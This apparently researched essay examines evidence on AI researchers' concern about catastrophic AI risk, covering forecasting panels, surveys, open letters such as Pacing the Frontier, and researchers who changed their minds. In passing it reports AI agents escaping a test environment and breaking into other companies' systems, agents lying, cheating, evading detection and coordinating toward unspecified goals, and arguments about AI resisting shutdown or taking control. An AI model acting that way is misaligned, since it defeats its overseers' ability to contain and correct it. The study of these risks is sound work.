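By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that progress on four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, was faster than either experts or superforecasters had expected. Experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But experts made larger errors than superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture, where progress was slower than both groups had forecast. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not give consistently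 higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

A track record of two or three years is therefore no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100. But the superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they expected slow progress. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would fully substitute for human labour or have a comparably profound effect. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to at least 1.5%. This is about half of the 3% that AI experts gave without that assumption, so faster progress alone would probably not bring the groups into agreement.

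### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public over three years. Asking the same people again is the most direct way to find out whether they have become more worried. The experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, so they are a broader group than published AI researchers.

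Wave 9 of the panel ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035.

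This threshold is far below extinction. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. A tenth of the world's population is about 820 million people, or 16 million times the 50-death minimum. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A fault in power-grid software could kill 50 people without any loss of control, since engineers could find the fault and switch the software off. That would be a serious harm from a deployed system, but not a mass harm.

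The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
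| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, compared with a 62% chance of the smaller event when no scenario was specified. Many forecasters explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach that scale, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

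The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Even without mass death, this would be a mass harm if the citizens could not later recover their power.

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

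The scale measures the size of the effect, not whether it is good or bad, and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Higher expectations of AI therefore do not necessarily mean greater concern. They could increase concern, however, because the wave 9 experts thought a catastrophe more likely if progress is rapid. Asking the same panellists the wave 9 questions again in later years would show whether this is happening.

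### A survey of leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, answered a survey. The 59 who agreed to share their answers put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

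The question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent's main worry was nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Not every estimate is mainly about extinction, either. Another respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

Readers soon pointed to selection bias in the results. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far off has little reason to become a leader in AI safety, and people who worry mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. One critic added that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with one school of thought, given them essays by some of its central figures and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the guests leaned towards that school but said many had probably answered before reading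 the essays.

The 25% is not good evidence that experts in general consider the danger large, since people often join this group because they already believe in the danger. The survey is more useful for showing which dangers safety specialists want to work on, and these extend well beyond loss of control. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to devote more resources to preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to the risk of AI itself taking over, though this came almost entirely from those who expected advanced AI after 2032.

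### Interviews with company and academic researchers

Severin Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and these interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than numbers alone. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the worst AI risks, but that share is hard to generalise because researchers who never think about the subject were unlikely to be invited. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and eight through related conference workshops. The other ten came from recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

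Eighteen participants said that automating AI research would amplify other AI risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth at some point in the interview, so at least 11 of the 25 must have both ranked automation among the worst risks and expressed such doubts. These views are compatible, because AI that only doubled the speed of research would still leave regulators further behind.

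Company researchers were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automated AI research. Besides self-selection and commercial hype, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists a third explanation from interviewees, that company staff see progress first-hand. One participant described watching colleagues' arguments against fast progress fail year after year.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If company researchers are ahead because they see results earlier, academics should come to agree with them as the results become public. If believers moved to companies, the gap could persist. According to Field, the subject is gaining ground in academia, and a leading machine-learning conference held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Both developments fit the first prediction. However, the four former company researchers in the study had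 also seen progress from the inside, and their views on the path to automation were mixed, though four people are too few to settle the matter.

Academics may also be more worried than they admit. One company researcher said that people at universities avoid the topic for fear of losing funding. If that fear fades, academics could start voicing worries they already had, and a survey would record this as a rise in concern.

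### Does knowledge raise concern, or concern lead to knowledge?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), an earlier survey, suggests another reason for the disagreement: many AI researchers do not know the main ideas of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Instrumental convergence is the usual argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown, but only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents were about as unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people.

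Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The link is weaker than this comparison suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, explaining only about 5% of the variation in answers. Unfamiliarity and indifference also don't always go together. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

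The link may mean that knowledge raises concern. Someone who has never asked why an AI system might resist shutdown may assume that an off switch solves the problem, and may become less confident after hearing the argument. The survey at Harvard University's public event on AI risk, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, supports this. Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the danger afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

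The study had no comparison group, and its co-author Nate Soares was the speaker who argued that AI could cause extinction. Some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree or changed their minds only temporarily. Before the event, attendees who knew more about the subject did not give significantly higher estimates than those who knew less.

The opposite reading is that concern leads people to seek out the knowledge. An engineer can build a successful career without the vocabulary of AI safety, so few researchers learn it by accident. Field's sample also included people already working in AI safety, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the academics and company researchers.

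A few specialists could have affected this result. About 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% who trusted the off switch were about four people. As a rough illustration, suppose eight of the 26 were safety specialists and none of them trusted the switch. Without them, the share would be four out of 18, or 22%. In such a small sample, the gap between 22% and the 41% among other respondents could be due to chance.

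Field also ran an experiment that could help separate the two readings. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on opinions. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for studying a field.

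The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned forecasters is a tougher test of the idea that knowledge raises concern, because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject. They could explain the case for worry, yet their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. This shows that people can understand the arguments and remain unconvinced, but these were confirmed sceptics, and ordinary researchers might react differently.

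The second reading therefore probably explains more of the link among AI researchers, although a first encounter with the arguments seems to change some newcomers' views. Following researchers from before they learn about AI safety until some years later would test this better than comparing people who already differ. If the second reading is right, teaching more researchers about instrumental convergence would by itself do little to raise concern. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said real-world demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities would change their estimates.

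## Joint statements signed by researchers

Survey answers are usually anonymous, but most people who sign a public statement give their name and employer. Prominent AI researchers have signed five major statements on advanced AI since 2015. The stated harm has changed from unspecified "pitfalls" to human extinction and loss of control. The signatories of the newest statement all work at AI companies. The requests range from more research to a ban, so the signature totals can't be read as a trend.

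### Five statements compared

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised three of the five statements: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023). Two more nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

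| Date | Harm in the text | Request | Signatories | Deployed-system harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | 11,251, including many AI professors | None |
| March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | 31,810, open to anyone | Propaganda, and liability for harm |
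| May 2023 | Extinction | Treating the risk as a global priority | AI scientists, company heads and other public figures (no total in the press release) | None |
| October 2025 | Many, from economic obsolescence to extinction | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 134,015, open to anyone | None |
| July 2026 | AI progress too fast for people to understand or control | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,386 company employees by September | None |

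None of the five texts mentions bias or discrimination, which are central concerns in AI ethics.

### From "pitfalls" to extinction

Just over 70 scientists and safety researchers were the first to sign the 2015 letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge University centre on existential risk. A signature is not evidence of concern about mass harm in particular, because people with very different worries could support the letter's main demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A biased hiring tool fails to meet that demand as clearly as an AI system that seizes power. Nick Bostrom and Oren Etzioni both signed, a year before Etzioni publicly disputed Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI. Thomas Dietterich, another early signatory, later declined the AI Impacts survey because of its questions about extinction.

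The pause letter of March 2023 was much more specific. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and wanted governments to step in if they did not do so quickly. The signatories feared propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The letter is the only one of the five texts that clearly combines the two kinds of concern. Systems already in use can spread propaganda, and the letter's proposals for audits, watermarks and legal liability would apply to ordinary products. Its footnotes cite Bostrom's book on superintelligence alongside the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on harms from language models, whose authors responded with a counter-statement about present harm. The pause itself would have affected only future systems, and FLI explained in *FAQs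 about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not cover products already on the market. FLI later wrote in *Statement* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded".

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The aim was to help experts voice a concern that many found difficult to raise, and to show them how many others shared it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

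The sentence does not commit signatories to any policy or mention present harms, although the press release calls it "crucial" to deal with those harms. Signing did not necessarily mean indifference to them. One signatory, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later argued against strictly separating social from existential risks.

The October 2025 statement made the strongest demand, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its preamble contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools" that could bring health and prosperity, and does not mention harm from such tools. One supporter, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, interpreted the call for a "prohibition" as a principle that did not have to involve any particular short-term policy.

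The public could sign this statement too. Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed it alongside Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement is therefore good evidence of a wide coalition, but the number of signatures is nearly useless for measuring researchers' opinions.

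Organisers can address both kinds of harm in one statement, as FLI and Encode Justice did in October 2023 when they published a letter asking for three American policies to address current and future harms of AI.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its signatories write that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

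The signatories add that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not call for a pause, mention extinction, or specify what the tools should be or when to use them.

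In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks these omissions were deliberate and wise. People could sign if they wanted preparations for a slowdown but thought it was too early to slow down, and they did not have to endorse a particular view of the danger.

Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic could also sign the statement without opposing management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies officially endorsed it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

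In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an earlier letter that warned of grave risks to humanity and called on AI companies to be more open and to accept criticism (Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*). Signing it meant publicly criticising the industry's management, which made it very different from the later letter. The increase from 13 signatories to more than 1,100 therefore does not show how much more worried employees had become.

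### Who signed it

A copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) contains 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62 and other companies 18. By September the total was 1,386.

Many signatories hold senior positions. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, were on the September list. thezvi pointed out that xAI, which makes the Grok models, was conspicuously missing at launch.

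Most employees did not sign. thezvi reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on launch day by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough. Google's is probably too high, because the employee count appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. None of the three shares is limited to researchers. The signatories include a recruiter and an account executive, and the employee counts include all staff, such as lawyers and salespeople.

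Anthropic employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI employees. They may be more worried, perhaps because Anthropic attracts people who care about safety. They may also have been influenced by seeing their chief executive and several co-founders sign. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why they signed

At launch, 70 of the 1,134 signatories had published comments. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to write one, so the comments are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each view is.

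That range is wide. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous and wanted only the option to slow down later. An anonymous Google employee favoured more time to understand AI "even if the risk is very low".

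Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. Comments like Clyde's show that some signatories wanted a slowdown, so a signature is weak evidence of support for any particular pace.

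Several people described changes in their own work. By July 2026, Alex Cloud of Anthropic no longer wrote code, and Claude ran experiments from general instructions. A year earlier, Cloud had written code and asked Claude for suggestions. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, said the models were doing more of the work every month, but he was unsure where the acceleration would end. These accounts support the idea that company staff worry about automated research partly because they see it happening.

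John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. If each researcher believes nobody else would accept a slowdown, none will propose one, even if most would privately support it. A public list of signatories can correct that mistaken belief without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. The Center for AI Safety had given a similar reason for its 2023 statement, which Schulman also signed.

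Although the text concerns only automated research, some signatories were also worried about other harms, including those of deployed systems. Jason Bohrer of Meta listed cyberattacks and weapons alongside loss of control. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic mentioned labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta described a spectrum from "present-day discrimination and privacy violations" to loss of control. Laura Weidinger of Google, lead author of a well-known 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

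### Criticism of the statement

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky accused the companies of bad faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories answer that a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. This is a reasonable defence for an engineer, but chief executives could at least promise to slow down if their competitors did.

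In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. Companies can evidently take some safety measures on their own, though this one does not slow development by itself.

Other critics suspected the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The Next Web calls this unproven, but some signatories had related worries. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would drive the most advanced ones into private use, where outsiders could not examine them.

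The industry was also divided. Four days before the statement appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter in favour of open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A company can support open models and also prepare for a slowdown, but a slowdown is harder to enforce once powerful models are freely available. On the day that Meta AI's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", which suggests that a company's official position is a poor guide to what its researchers believe.

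Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, thought the statement was too weak. He found its opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed" absurdly mild for a danger that might destroy civilisation. He argued that if experts disagreed in the same way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers might take to mean hacking by today's models while signatories had a takeover in mind. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control".

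thezvi preferred that wording but thought the word "stop" would have cost many signatures. If so, the length of the list depends directly on how mild the text is. A blunter statement with 300 signatures could have been stronger evidence of concern about mass harm.

### Objections from governments and from China

The signatories want tools that could allow rivals to slow down together, and they agree that nobody should have to slow down alone. If American laboratories slow down, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "why would China wait?" President Trump gave much the same reason in September for rejecting a slowdown. This is a strong objection to slowing down alone, but it defeats the signatories' request only if China would refuse any joint arrangement.

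Chinese reactions so far have been discouraging. In the best-known one, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". He was replying to an essay that Amodei published on 12 September, not to the July statement. Amodei had argued for a slowdown but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the essay as a call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities.

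Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, argued that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. This is a fair criticism of proposals that combine a slowdown with restrictions on Chinese companies. It applies less well to *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for an international effort and does not mention China.

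Some opponents object to any slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. That position would be an obstacle to a slowdown even if American proposals were not aimed at China at all.

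Chinese officials worry about AI, but partly about different harms. In September the minister of state security listed six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Not all Chinese researchers agree with Gao's priorities. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the extinction statement in 2023.

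### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 FLI publicised a statement aimed at a single company, Anthropic. The signatories want to curb the company's political influence and reject what they call its "reckless bid for technological dominance". They object above all to its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. FLI's announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), warns that this could produce uncontrollable systems and kill millions of people.

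The signatories include Nobel laureates, winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. FLI co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre also signed. Most of the people FLI names are not AI researchers, so the statement is mainly evidence of opposition from prominent people outside AI research.

FLI argues that Anthropic warns about automated research while racing to achieve it. In the announcement, FLI cites Anthropic's disclosure in its stock-market filing that Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. FLI also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop its work on recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws requiring its competitors to do the same.

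In June, Anthropic had argued that a badly designed slowdown would let the least cautious developers catch up. That is a reason against one company stopping alone, but not against binding rules for everyone. People who share a fear of recursive self-improvement can still take opposite sides in this dispute, because some think a cautious company should stay at the frontier and others think its presence there speeds up the race.

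The announcement also exaggerates what experts believe. Aguirre writes that "most experts" expect people to lose control of AI systems that improve themselves or build their own successors. The AI Impacts surveys did not find this. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment were 5% or 10%.

### What signature counts can show

The kinds of people willing to sign public statements have changed. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety said that no leaders from Meta had signed its extinction statement. In 2026 Meta AI's chief scientist and dozens of other Meta employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Part of that change came from hiring, as Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta in 2026, had signed the 2023 statement as a professor at Berkeley.

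Many of the most prominent signatories had also signed earlier statements. At least seven of the first 20 people on the September list had signed the extinction statement, and two of those, Legg and Sutskever, had also signed the 2015 letter. Their signatures show that they have stayed concerned, more than that their concern has grown.

Tracking one signatory across several statements can be more informative than comparing totals. Bengio signed all four of the earlier statements, asking for research in 2015 and a ban in 2025. This fits a growing sense of urgency, but it does not show how much his estimate of the danger changed.

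The number of signatures on a statement does not show what share of a field agrees with it. At a company with 1,000 researchers, a statement would get 100 signatures if 100 researchers agreed and all of them signed, or if 600 agreed but 500 of them were too busy to sign, disliked the wording or feared the attention. *Pacing the Frontier* also reached only company employees, so it provides no information about university researchers.

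Signature totals also depend on the date of the count. The 2015 letter grew from about 70 signatures to nearly 7,000 by the time *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) appeared in AI Magazine that winter, and later passed 11,000. The 2025 superintelligence statement had 32,214 signatures when *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* appeared, 71,390 at a later count and 134,015 in FLI's list of its letters. The 2026 statement's total is 99% below that last figure, but only employees of a few companies could sign it, so the drop doesn't show that concern fell.

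Signature counts also can't be used to rank researchers' worries. In another 2026 letter, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the letter was about misuse rather than loss of control. Only 521 people from the same two companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch. Even if everyone who signed between launch and September worked at one of them, the total would be 773. More employees may have signed the military letter because they care more about military misuse, or because their employers were negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

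## Researchers who changed their minds, resigned or disagreed

A few researchers have explained what they used to believe and what changed their minds, which a signature on a joint statement does not show. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most cited computer scientists in the world, became alarmed in 2023 because language models had improved much faster than they expected. Warnings from company staff in September 2026 attracted far more attention, but few of these people said they had recently changed their minds, and several said the fear was already common among their colleagues.

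### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds in 2023

Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, and had expected AI to take at least 30 to 50 years to become as capable as people. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google. He told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

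Hinton gave his reasons at a conference that month, according to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said models like GPT-4 were starting to show common sense and seemed to know a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain. Copies of a model could also share what they learned. If a thousand copies each studied a different subject, every copy could end up knowing all thousand, whereas a physicist can only pass on quantum mechanics by teaching it slowly.

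These are reasons to expect very capable AI, but they don't show that it would be dangerous. To argue that it would be, Hinton relied on instrumental convergence. He expected that someone would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that gaining more control would be one of them. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that "nobody knows the answer" to how to prevent AI from ever wanting control. The instrumental convergence argument was years old by then, but Hinton had changed his estimate of how soon it would matter.

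According to TIME, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes him as saying in April 2023 that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion, and that a year earlier he probably would not have signed the letter calling for a pause.

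That August, Bengio explained the change in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had ignored the harmful uses of his research because its results seemed so far from human abilities, and he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of AI. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now expected it within 5 to 20 years. Bengio had signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI, so even someone who signed it could have given loss of control little thought.

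### What Hinton and Bengio say in 2026

Forbes Australia's Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now says that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. When Kennedy (2026) asked him, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, whether AI might exterminate humanity, Hinton answered that there was "a significant chance of that".

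Hinton's estimates have changed less than this language suggests. He first put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 10%, without specifying a time period, and in December 2024 he put it at 10% to 20% within 30 years. In September 2026 he called 10% a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives his recent range as 10% to 20%. AI improved enormously over those years, so either it improved about as fast as he had come to expect, or his figures are too rough to reflect a change. His remark to CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" supports the second explanation.

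His position on remedies seems to have moved further. In 2023 he thought that stopping AI development might be rational but that expecting it to happen was naive, because companies and countries compete. By November 2026 he wanted a rapid slowdown, Kennedy reports, and was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should keep developing AI in case China gets there first.

In 2023 Bengio had to infer the danger of AI from the speed of progress, but he now relies more on what AI has already done. His post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Five days later, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for safeguards similar to nuclear arms controls. The recent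 incidents are better evidence than the speed of progress because other people can investigate them, although an agent that escapes a test is still a long way from a permanent loss of control.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because he considered it more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In his posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

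Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. In his account, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making that decision alone. He told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by the abilities of current models.

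Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to one of Coxon's posts by writing "Jacob is correct here" and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". Coxon had written that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability, and Hubinger's estimate covers a period more than twice as long. Hubinger described the risk from current models as low. He was concerned that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

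Other company staff also expressed fear, some more cautiously. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity and found the current pace "frankly terrifying".

On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and added that he was using the numbers to state his beliefs, not reporting the result of a precise model.

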